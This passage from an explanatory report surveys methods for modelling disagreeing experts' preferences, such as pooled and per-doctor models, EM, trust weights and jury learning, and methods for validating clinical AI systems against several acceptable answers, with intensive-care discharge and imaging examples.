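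With more than two options, pooling can also put the wrong one first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a pooled Bradley–Terry model, given enough comparisons of every pair, ranks options by their average win rate against the others, as the Borda count voting rule does. Suppose 60 doctors prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the pooled model ranks B first even though 60 of the 100 doctors prefer A to B. Without C, A would have come first. The 60 could also put A first by falsely ranking B last, which would cut B's average to 40%.

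Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of values for each option rather than a single value. In a dataset that mixed two instructions, to prefer helpful answers and to prefer harmless ones, their method detected the conflict without any information about it. A developer can tell from a wide range that the pooled data omit something that affects the answers, but can't tell which expert holds which view unless the model also uses a record of who gave each answer.

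### One true answer and an error rate for each expert

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model assumes that every case has one true answer. Each expert has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, which gives the chance that the expert answers j when the truth is k. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) spells out, the model also assumes that experts behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent once the truth is fixed. So

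P(truth is k, given the answers) ∝ πₖ × φ₁(k, answer 1) × φ₂(k, answer 2) × …

where πₖ is how common k is overall and φ₁, φ₂ and so on come from the experts' tables.

The estimates of the tables and the true answers depend on each other, so the method alternates between them. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the usual loop, which starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting how often each expert departs from it. The loop then uses these error rates to recalculate the probable truth for every case, and repeats the counting and recalculation until the answers stop changing. Statisticians call this expectation–maximisation (EM).

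Suppose the loop has estimated that one doctor is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, on a yes/no question where both answers are equally common. The first doctor says yes and the other two say no. The weight for yes is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the weight for no is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of yes is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 80%, so the model's answer is yes even though most of the doctors said no.

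That is sensible when a true answer exists whatever anybody says, as it does for which organ a tissue sample came from. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for analysing pathology slides, uses a version of the method in which an AI model labels each slide several times from different views. Even with no correct labels to learn from, the method found the model's main mistakes, such as labelling heart tissue as muscle.

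Discharge decisions are different because a doctor who disagrees with the majority may not be wrong. Suppose ten doctors agree about the clear cases, but seven would send borderline patients to the ward and three would keep them another night. The opening vote makes discharge the correct answer for every borderline patient. The other three then seem to make frequent errors, so their votes count for less in the next round, and the model ends up almost certain that every borderline patient should leave. Their confusion matrices correctly show that these three keep patients whom their colleagues would discharge, but it is a mistake to treat that difference as an error rate. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the basic model also has no term for how difficult a case is. The model therefore can't represent the fact that the three disagree only about borderline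 patients.

### A separate output for each doctor

Random labelling errors do little harm to a model trained on plenty of data. In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the labels on a set of handwritten digits, and a network trained on the result misread only 8.23% of new digits. A doctor's lasting habits don't cancel out as random errors do, so Guan and colleagues designed a network that learns each doctor's habits separately.

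The study used 126,522 photographs of the retina, which 54 ophthalmologists (some still in training) had graded for diabetic damage on a five-step scale. One shared network analyses each photograph, and separate output layers predict the grade each doctor would give. The thirty doctors who had each graded at least 1,000 photographs got their own output layers, and the rest shared one. Training on a photograph does not change the output layers of doctors who did not grade it. The researchers then combined the outputs into a single grade for each of 3,547 other photographs and compared it with the consensus of three retina specialists.

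| Method | Wrong grades |
|---|---|
| One output, trained on the doctors' average grades | 23.83% |
| One output, after an EM method had corrected the grades | 23.74% |
| Separate outputs, averaged | 21.86% |
| Separate outputs, weighted | 20.58% |

Knowing who gave each grade clearly helped. Correcting the grades beforehand, with a relative of Dawid and Skene's method, achieved almost nothing. But the target was a consensus that none of the modelled doctors had helped to write, so the study does not show how well each output predicted its own doctor. The weights also came from how well the outputs, in combination, predicted colleagues' grades, which could work against a doctor with an unusual standard. (Guan and colleagues point out that an output as good as the others but with different errors would tend to gain weight.)

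### A few types of expert

If there are many experts and each has answered only a few questions, a developer can assume that they fall into a small number of types. A mixture model gives each type its own values:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over types t of wₜ / (1 + exp(−(vₜ(A) − vₜ(B))))

where wₜ is the share of experts, or of answers, belonging to type t. In the pooling example, two types of equal size with value differences of 2.2 and −2.2 would describe the doctors correctly. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) fits such a model to preferences about language models' answers with a form of EM. It alternates between estimating which type each comparison came from and re-estimating the types. The paper proves that the procedure settles down, though not that it settles on the best possible set of types.

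The data may not be enough to identify the types. *MoPLEx* (2026) shows that two different mixtures of k types can predict the same rankings if each ranking covers no more than 2k − 1 options. In its simulations, a mixture fitted to pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing at recovering more than two types, but one fitted to rankings of more than 2k options recovered them. So a hospital that suspected three schools of thought among its doctors would learn more by asking them to rank seven plans than by asking for many separate choices between two. The result applies to rankings considered one at a time. If the hospital also records who gave each answer, the model can use each doctor's answers together, which gives it much more information.

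*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews related work on why binary choices can fail to distinguish subgroups with different preferences, and mentions adding a third possible answer as one remedy. Saravanan and colleagues similarly found that a "no preference" option provides information that forced choices conceal.

### Choosing a jury

A pooled model already favours the views of whoever supplied the most labels, which in a hospital's records might be the doctor who works the most shifts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how each rater would judge a new item and has the user choose explicitly which raters should count.

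"Jury Learning" tests its model on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. The model predicts each person's rating from the text of the comment and the rater's identity and background, such as gender, race and politics. The user chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median jury's verdict. It can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

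On new comments, the full model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. The error was 0.81 when the model had only the raters' backgrounds, not their identities, and 0.90 for a pooled model. Most of the improvement over the pooled model therefore came from information about the individual rather than the group. The pooled model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full model.

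Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Participants in the original dataset were mostly white, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, which changed the classification of 14% of comments. The pooled model was least accurate about the people whose opinions the moderators most wanted to include. For the jurors they chose, it was off by 1.05 points, compared with 0.62 for the full model.

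A hospital could build a jury of intensive-care doctors and the ward doctors who receive their patients. It could then try another jury without asking anyone to answer the questions again, which it could not do with a real panel.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an expert

Another approach assumes that all experts are trying to report the same values but that some are bad at it. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), the system learns one set of values R for everybody and a trust weight α for each expert:

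P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

An expert with α = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. An expert with α = 0 chooses at random, so their answers have no effect on R. If α is negative, the expert tends to choose the worse option, and the system counts a choice of A as evidence for B.

Reversing an expert's answers makes sense if the expert has made a systematic mistake. For instance, among the three psychiatrists who rated AI answers, psychiatrist C gave the highest ratings on both harm scales. If C read the scales upside down, reversing C's ratings would recover what C meant. But if C read them correctly and disagreed with the others about what was harmful, reversing the ratings would attribute to C the opposite of C's opinion.

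The comparisons alone can't show which experts to reverse, because changing the sign of every value and every trust weight leaves the formula's probabilities the same. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting with equal trust in all experts and equal values for all options, so that the majority determines the direction of the first update. The method got the direction right in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one who always opposed them, but it never did with one reliable expert and three opponents. With ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered opponents.

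The benefits can be large in the situation the method was designed for. On a simulated robot task in which one of four experts gave reversed feedback, the method reached a success rate of about 85%, while a standard method that weighted all experts equally stayed near zero. However, all the experts were simulated, and each followed the true reward, followed its reverse or guessed, so none represented a person with good reasons for holding different values.

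In the earlier example, seven doctors would discharge borderline patients and three would not. If the data contained only borderline patients, the method would learn negative weights for the three, which would turn their votes to keep a patient into votes for discharge. The model would fit the data very well, but it would count all ten doctors' answers as support for discharge.

In practice, the three doctors would probably agree with their colleagues about clear cases, which makes a complete reversal of their judgments less likely. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an expert who opposed the others only a quarter or half of the time, the expert's trust weight was near zero or slightly positive. With a weight like that, the three doctors would have little or no influence, which is better than having their judgments reversed but still wrong. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting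 a dissenter's judgments could override valid preferences when people have legitimately different values.

Clear cases can help a developer tell a mistake from a principled view. An expert who has misread the scale will rate even the clear cases backwards, while a cautious doctor will rate them correctly and disagree with colleagues only on the borderline ones. Asking the expert can also help.

The same problem can affect whole groups. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) use a similar formula in which the weight depends on information about the person, such as age or gender, and can also be negative. They interpret this weight as rationality or expertise. If older doctors had different values from younger ones, the difference could appear in such a model as a lack of expertise.

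### Eleven consultants, sixty patients

Sylolypavan and colleagues' study of eleven Glasgow intensive-care consultants shows what separate models can reveal and how hard they are to interpret. The 60 records that each consultant rated were hourly snapshots chosen at random from about 80,000. Each consultant's model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers compared the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half were from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

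The average pairwise kappa between the models' ratings was 0.255, with individual pairs ranging from −0.01 to 0.48. Average agreement was 0.21 for patients who left alive and 0.28 for those who died. When the researchers used readings from the last five hours and a looser conversion of ratings into outcomes, agreement rose to 0.587 for patients who died but only to 0.284 for those who left alive.

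Some of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the consultants' standards. Consultant C2 gave the middle rating, C, to 3.3% of the Glasgow records and the most severe rating, E, to 10%. Consultant C8 gave C to 36.7% and E to 1.7%. In Bern, each consultant's model produced much the same pattern of ratings as the consultant had, and the kappa between the two models was only 0.27. Both models had been among the best at reproducing their own consultants' ratings, so the difference between them is unlikely to be pure noise.

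However, 1.7% of 60 records is a single patient, so C8's model had to learn what C8 means by "severe cardiovascular instability" from one example. When the researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the Glasgow records and tested them on the rest, the models matched their own consultants on between 50% and 77% of records. Disagreements between models in Bern combine real differences between consultants, passing inconsistency in their ratings, and errors in estimating each consultant's standard from 60 cases. No consultant rated a record twice, so the researchers cannot separate these.

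Building two models of the same consultant from separate rounds of ratings would be a useful control. The kappa of 0.27 between C2 and C8 would be strong evidence of different standards if C2's two models agreed with each other at 0.8, but very little evidence if they agreed at 0.3.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested ways of combining the consultants' ratings. A model trained on the majority's ratings scored an F1 of 0.254 against the Bern patients' actual outcomes. They then took the majority vote only among consultants whose ratings were "learnable", meaning their models had scored above 0.7 on the Glasgow records. This raised the score to 0.438, better than almost all of the individual models. They recommend checking learnability before seeking a consensus.

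The improvement is large, but both scores are poor. F1 as calculated here equals the share of records classified correctly. Half the patients were discharged alive, so a rule that rated every patient A would have scored 0.50. The models scored so badly partly because any rating of B, C or D counted as wrong. The models of C2 and C4, two of the most learnable consultants, also correctly identified the most discharges. The selected group may have done better because it gave A ratings more readily, rather than because its judgment was sounder.

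Ratings can also be learnable without being expert. A consultant who rated everybody A would be perfectly learnable, while the ratings of one who weighed several readings together might appear erratic if the model had only 60 examples. Testing learnability does have one advantage over trust weights, because the result depends on whether a consultant's own ratings follow a pattern rather than whether they agree with colleagues' ratings. A consistent minority could pass the test, though it might still be outvoted afterwards.

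### Validating a model of one expert

The Bern records show whether the models predicted patients' outcomes, but not how the Glasgow consultants would have rated those patients. To validate a per-expert model (one fitted to a single expert's answers), developers need that expert to assess new cases without seeing the model's output.

A pooled model might match an expert's answers as well as the expert's own model does, so a high match rate isn't enough. The developers should also score the pooled model and the models of the expert's colleagues on the same answers. The table shows invented results for three doctors making yes/no discharge decisions.

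| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by A's model | 84% | 69% | 66% |
| Matched by B's model | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| Matched by C's model | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| Matched by the pooled model | 76% | 77% | 74% |
| Repeats own answer | 85% | 84% | 70% |
| Agreement ceiling | 85–92% | 84–91% | 70–82% |

The models of A and B each predict their own doctor better than the pooled model and the colleagues' models do, so they have captured something particular to that doctor. C's model has not, since the pooled model predicts C better. The hospital should therefore use the pooled model for C or collect more of C's answers.

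The last two rows show how much room for improvement remains. If a doctor repeats a share S of yes/no answers when shown the same cases again, the highest match rate any model can expect lies between

S and (1 + √(2S − 1)) / 2

Doctor C gives the same answer 70% of the time when shown a case twice. C might be certain about 40% of the cases and choose at random between two answers on the rest. No model could then expect to match more than 70% of C's answers (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). Or C might be equally unsure about every case and give the usual answer 82% of the time, which also produces a repeat rate of about 70% (0.82² + 0.18²). A model could then expect to match up to 82%. The pooled model's 74% may already be as good as possible for C, or it may be eight points too low. Showing C the same cases several more times would narrow the range.

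The doctors in Guan and colleagues' data repeated their own grades 70.7% of the time and matched one another's 55.4% of the time. With five grades, similar reasoning puts the highest possible accuracy for a model of one typical doctor between about 71% and 84%. If the 70.7% and 55.4% figures come from comparable photographs, about two thirds of the disagreement between doctors (29.3 of 44.6 points) came from each doctor's own inconsistency, and per-doctor models could capture only the remaining third.

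These comparisons need many cases. Suppose a doctor answers 100 new cases, and the doctor's own model and the pooled model disagree on 15 of them. If the doctor's own model is right on 10 of those and the pooled model on the other 5, the doctor's own model scores five points higher. But if the two models were equally good, the doctor's own model would still lead by at least that much about 15% of the time. The self-consistency estimate is also uncertain, since a measured 70% on 50 repeated cases could easily be 13 points off in either direction.

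The choice of test can also hide a per-expert model's strengths. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes a model that predicted each annotator's labels separately but did not beat a simpler, single-output model in a competition. The competition scored predictions of the overall answer and the amount of disagreement, not predictions of each annotator's labels. The paper attributes the low score to the model's emphasis on individual perspectives. That may be right, but the scores would look much the same if the model had learned the individuals badly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a later competition with separate tasks for predicting the distribution of answers to each item and predicting particular annotators' answers. A per-expert model needs the second kind of test.

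### New experts and whose model to use

Separate models require many answers from each expert. Guan and colleagues gave doctors their own outputs only if they had graded at least 1,000 photographs, which excluded 24 of the 54. With very few answers, the calculation can fail. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulated people who each made 20 comparisons, and notes that with so few, someone's choices can be so consistent that the best-fitting weights are infinite. For instance, if a doctor picks the less invasive plan all 20 times, a larger weight on invasiveness always fits slightly better. The usual solution is to penalise large weights.

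A developer can also pull each expert's weights towards the group's average, relying on the average less as that expert gives more answers. This works well for typical experts. But an unusual expert will look typical until they have given enough answers, and Gordon and colleagues warn that models can rely too much on data from other people in this way.

A newly hired consultant has not yet given any answers, so the hospital could start with the pooled model or the average for the consultant's specialty, although group membership added little in the toxicity data. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that a language model could predict an annotator's labels from examples of their earlier labels in its prompt. A new consultant might therefore need to rate only a modest set of cases, without any retraining of the model, but the hospital would have to test the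 predictions on that consultant's later decisions.

Even if every model were accurate, the hospital would still have to decide which doctor's model to use. An assistant that drafts one doctor's orders can follow that doctor's model, including the doctor's mistakes, but the patient's treatment would then depend on who was on duty, as it does now.

A rule for the whole hospital has to combine the models, and one way is to let each model vote, as members of a jury do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) suggests learning the values of each type of user and taking a weighted average, which can produce a different answer. Suppose 70% of doctors favour plan A by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale and 30% favour plan B by 3. A majority vote and a pooled model both choose A, the latter because A wins about 53% of comparisons. The weighted average favours B, because A's average advantage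 is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

A difference of 3 means only that these doctors choose B 95% of the time. They might consider A dangerous, or they might have a mild but consistent preference for B. Averaging the values seems fairer to a minority that cares strongly, but it would give these doctors the same influence in either case. The hospital would have to ask them how much the choice matters to them.

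## Validation tests that allow several acceptable answers

Suppose seven of ten senior doctors would send a patient to the general ward and three would keep her overnight. A test that accepts only the majority's answer counts keeping her as an error, although three experienced doctors would do it. Developers can avoid this by scoring the system against the whole spread of experts' answers, comparing it with the experts as if it were one of them, asking experts whether its decisions are acceptable, or tracking what happens to patients.

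### Scoring against the spread of answers

If a system reports a probability instead of a bare yes or no, developers can compare it with the share of experts who say yes. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the system's probability and an expert's answer, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If a share p of experts say yes and the system reports q, the average score is

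p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) term in the Brier score, where p is the share of experts who say yes, comes from the experts' disagreement, and no system can reduce it. The rest of the score is the system's own error. If 60% of experts say yes, a system that reports 60% has an average score of 0.24, and one that reports 100% has an average of 0.40. Both would have the same match rate, because both lean towards yes. With the Brier score, a system no longer gains by hiding disagreement.

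Such scores suit the diagnosis of skin conditions from photographs, because dermatologists often write a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, tested a system on 963 cases for which three dermatologists had set the reference diagnosis. The system's first choice was correct in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for other dermatologists. When a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top three counted, the figures were 90% and 75%. The top-three score allows several answers, but only one of them can be correct. It also favours whoever lists more diagnoses, so a dermatologist who listed only one or two had fewer chances to be right.

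Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, used Liu and colleagues' data to question the reference diagnosis. The usual method gives each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then treats the condition with the highest total as the correct diagnosis. In one case, six dermatologists mostly suspected either a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If tied conditions each get the full weight for their rank, hemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33, so a model that lists hemangioma but not melanoma among its three guesses is scored as fully correct.

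Stutz and colleagues instead drew 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the six lists and recorded which condition ranked first in each. The model that left out melanoma included the top condition in 70% of the draws, while a model that listed both conditions included it in all of them. Across the dataset, the top diagnosis was uncertain in at least a quarter of cases, and a model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the best and worst draws. When the researchers tested whether a model's top two or three conditions were the same as the dermatologists', scores fell steeply and the four models ranked in a different order.

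The results depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. With low trust, the draws spread out and accuracy falls. Stutz and colleagues could not tell which level of trust was right, so they reported results for a range. The results also depend on the method used to turn lists into probabilities. With a different method, the model that had left out melanoma scored 52% instead of 70%.

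### Rankings and confidence

For yes/no findings, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version of the AUC, the ranking measure from the retina study, that weights each case by the experts' votes. If six of ten radiologists call an X-ray positive, it counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative.

Take three X-rays that 100%, 60% and 0% of radiologists call positive. A majority vote makes the first two positive, so any model that ranks the last one lowest has a perfect AUC of 1. The "soft" AUC is 0.89 for a model that ranks all three in the right order, and 0.71 for one that ranks the contested X-ray above the unanimous one. (Even the right order falls short of 1, because the contested X-ray is partly positive and partly negative and can't outrank itself.)

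When Lionetti and colleagues ranked the models on a public leaderboard for detecting enlarged hearts by soft AUC instead of ordinary AUC, the top model dropped to sixth and the fourth-placed model came first. The soft scores of the top six all lay between 0.832 and 0.836, so the reordering could easily be chance. The change was larger for collapsed lungs in another dataset, where one model led another by 0.958 to 0.928 on ordinary AUC but trailed it by 0.903 to 0.924 on soft AUC.

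Majority votes can also make a system overconfident. A well-calibrated system that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, but whether it is right depends on whose answer counts. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a mix of clear cases and cases on which 70% of experts gave one answer and 30% another, then adjusted a model's confidence to fit the majority's answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points when they scored the model against the majority, but grew from 6.26 to 9.64 points against individual experts. The adjustment had made the model nearly certain about cases on which 30% of experts would disagree.

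Tao and colleagues found that adjusting the model to one randomly chosen answer per case worked about as well as using the full spread of answers. In the example, a random expert gives the minority answer 30% of the time, so over many cases the model learns the right level of confidence. However, only the datasets of everyday photographs and sentence pairs contained disagreements between real people. For the two sets of skin images, the researchers generated the disagreements from assumptions about which conditions dermatologists confuse.

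A system that matches the spread of experts' answers also matches their mistakes. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) gave six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, 190 skin images that every neural network in a set had misclassified and 80 that every network had got right. On the difficult images, the dermatologists agreed somewhat with one another (kappa 0.275) but barely with the recorded diagnoses (0.08). On the other images, the figures were 0.456 and 0.61. Some of the recorded diagnoses for the difficult images may be wrong, since the researchers chose images on which every network disagreed with the record. The dermatologists also found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose properly. A developer who wants to learn values should remove images like these before treating the disagreement as meaningful.

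### Treating the system as one more expert

An interchangeability test checks whether a system agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases. Researchers leave out one annotator at a time and compare that person with the system. The person or the system wins a case by agreeing with more of the remaining annotators, and equal agreement is a tie.

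Suppose the annotators are doctors A, B and C, and the researchers leave out A. If B, C and the system all choose to discharge a patient but A chooses to keep the patient, the system wins. If B and C disagree, the system and A must tie, because either answer matches exactly one of them.

The system beats A if it wins or ties nearly as often as A does. Calderon and colleagues allow a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts, because experts are expensive. If A wins or ties on 90% of cases, the system must do so on significantly more than 70%. It passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

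On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six language models passed the test. One dataset contained images of skin lesions, which six trained annotators had scored for five features associated with melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none, although the models' correlations with the annotators' scores were similar (0.73 and 0.67). Models generally passed on features related to colour but did poorly on those related to shape.

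The test works badly when experts are divided. Suppose a share p of doctors favour the popular answer on every case, and the "system" is a coin. The two remaining doctors both give the popular answer with probability p², and the doctor who was left out is then more likely than the coin to match them, by p − 0.5. They both give the unpopular answer with probability (1 − p)², and the coin then has the same advantage over the doctor. On the rest they disagree, and the coin and the doctor tie. The coin's average shortfall is therefore

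(p − 0.5) × (p² − (1 − p)²) = (2p − 1)² / 2

| Share favouring the popular answer | Coin's shortfall | Within the 0.2 allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.02 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.18 | Barely |
| 90% | 0.32 | No |

With 100 evenly split cases, the coin would almost always pass. With enough cases, it would pass whenever fewer than about 82% of doctors favoured the popular answer.

Calderon and colleagues write that high disagreement makes a system less likely to pass, because it adds noise to every comparison. This is true if the allowance is small or there are few cases. With no allowance, a coin flip and a system exactly as good as the doctors would both rarely pass on evenly split cases. With an allowance of 0.2 and 100 cases, the allowance outweighs the noise.

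Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, describe a successor that is harder to pass by flipping a coin. It repeatedly draws three people's answers to each case, replaces one with the system's, and compares agreement within the mixed panel to agreement within the original. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. Different people can answer different cases, and the researchers don't need to know who gave which answer.

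Replacing one of three people with a random guesser cuts chance-corrected agreement to about a third of its original value, because two of the three pairs now include the guesser. If agreement started at 0.2, it drops by about 0.13, more than the 0.08 the test allows. If it started at 0.1, it drops by about 0.07, which is within the 0.09 allowed. This fits the simulations, in which a random model never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but began to pass below that. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

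The researchers tried 18 models on up to 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. For one set of everyday photographs, they also knew the correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer.

The test is less suitable when the experts hold different values. Omar and colleagues simulated a large group of people and a small one, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the large group usually passed. A model that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated, even though its answers were correct for the small group. Calderon and colleagues' test has the same bias, and they prove that the ideal system for yes/no and other categorical questions always gives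 the majority's answer. If researchers know which group each person belongs to, they can test the system within each group. Otherwise, Omar and colleagues suggest a version that also fails a system if it makes the panel agree too much, since that would mean it had hidden real differences.

### Asking whether a decision is acceptable

Two answers can differ without either being bad for the patient. Liu and colleagues point out that if a rash could be eczema or psoriasis, a doctor may start a steroid cream without deciding between them. If it could be eczema or tinea, a fungal infection, the same cream might make it worse. Both confusions lower a match rate equally, but a doctor asked whether the cream was acceptable would object only if tinea was possible.

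In an acceptability study, experts who did not treat the patient read the case and a decision, without knowing whether a doctor or the system made it. They then say whether the decision is acceptable, even if they would have decided differently. The question should be concrete, such as "Would you object if a colleague did this?"

Allowing several acceptable answers would have helped in the Turkish study of ChatGPT's discharge advice, which measured only agreement. ChatGPT matched the treating doctors on 77.6% of borderline patients. Suppose independent doctors had judged the remaining patients blind and found ChatGPT's advice acceptable for half of them. If they had also accepted the advice that matched the treating doctors' decisions, ChatGPT would have scored about 89%.

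A high acceptability score may only mean that the raters are lenient. Suppose they accept 92% of the doctors' decisions and 90% of the system's, but would also accept the opposite of the doctors' decision 84% of the time. Flipping a coin to decide would then score 88%, halfway between 84% and 92%. Although the system scores almost as well as the doctors, it would be only two points better than a coin flip. Researchers can detect this by including the opposite decisions among those the raters judge. They should also report each rater's acceptance rate, because one rater may object only to dangerous decisions and another to anything unusual.

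Raters may also defer to the system if they know that a recommendation came from a well-regarded AI, because they may assume they missed something. Hiding the source helps only if the wording doesn't give it away, so the researchers should put every decision into the same format. Even then, a rater who reads a confident recommendation before thinking about the patient may go along with it, as some of the lung-nodule radiologists may have done with their colleagues' marks. Asking raters to write down their own decision first reduces this risk, but it may make them stricter, because they have a decision to defend. A study could have half the raters decide first and half read the recommendation first, then measure the difference.

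Judging decisions one at a time can also hide a bad policy. Few doctors would object to keeping one borderline patient in intensive care for another night. A system that kept every borderline patient could therefore score very well on acceptability while filling the unit and delaying surgery for people who need its beds. Raters should see how many patients the system would keep in a typical week, as well as the individual decisions.

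### Following what happens to patients

Outcomes can reveal mistakes that experts share. If two radiologists tend to overlook the same kind of tumour, each will score well against the other, but the tumours will still grow. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

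The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Researchers can count them without checking whether the AI agreed with another reader. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but it could not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

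Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while doctors later diagnosed about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from the small fall in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been caught at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Even so, the trial is much better evidence of benefit than a high match rate with radiologists would have been.

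The trial did not set out to test whether the software learned radiologists' preferences, and its results aren't evidence that the software did. A system can improve outcomes because it reads scans more accurately, even if it trades misses against false alarms differently from the experts it learned from. The table compares the partly informed radiologist in the pneumonia example with two imaginary systems that read the same 1,000 X-rays better. It shows the total harm for each, counting each false alarm as 1.

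| | Missed | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts as 6.71 | Harm if a miss counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 20 | 270 | 404 | 670 |
| System X | 10 | 200 | 267 | 400 |
| System Y | 18 | 100 | 221 | 460 |

Both systems do less harm than the radiologist whichever value is right, so a trial of either would find a benefit. But a radiologist who thinks a miss is 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, the average that Chan and colleagues estimated, should prefer System Y, while one who thinks it is 20 times as bad should prefer System X. A trial could therefore succeed even if the developer had inferred the wrong value.

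A system can also score badly in a trial even though it inferred the experts' preferences correctly. Suppose it correctly infers that a group of doctors favour comfort over aggressive treatment for dying patients. In a trial that counted only survival, it would look worse than a system that wrongly inferred they favour aggressive treatment. The researchers' choice of outcome is a judgment about what matters, which the experts may not share.

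Outcomes are also hard to use without random assignment. If a doctor sends a patient to the ward and the system would have kept her in intensive care, nobody learns what another night there would have done. Comparing outcomes when the system and the doctors agreed with outcomes when they disagreed doesn't solve this, because the disputed cases were probably less clear-cut to begin with.

### A study of discharge decisions

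Suppose a hospital has trained a system to recommend when patients should leave intensive care, and wants to know whether the system has learned the consultants' preferences. Before collecting any data, the developers define the consultants' preference in writing as the decision that most of the hospital's consultants would make from the patient's record, assuming that both the unit and the ward have free beds.

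The developers finalise the system and collect the records of the next 300 patients who don't need a ventilator. They randomly assign ten consultants to two panels of five, which never confer. Every consultant reads all 300 records alone, without seeing the system's recommendations. For each patient, the consultant estimates the chance of having to return to intensive care within a week, chooses whether to discharge, and says whether the opposite decision would be acceptable. Six weeks later, each consultant answers 60 of the cases again. The consultants make 3,600 decisions in total, which takes each of them 12 hours at two minutes per case.

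The developers use Panel 1 to sort the cases by level of agreement and Panel 2 to score the system. If the same panel did both, chance agreement on a case would make it look easy and also raise the highest possible score on it. The table shows invented results, with the agreement ceiling beside each score. The ceilings assume the mix of cases in the earlier 100-case example.

| Panel 1's split | Cases | System matches a Panel 2 consultant | Agreement ceiling |
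|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 170 | 90% | 93–94% |
| 4–1 | 73 | 74% | 79–85% |
| 3–2 | 57 | 54% | 55–72% |
| All | 300 | 79% | 83–88% |

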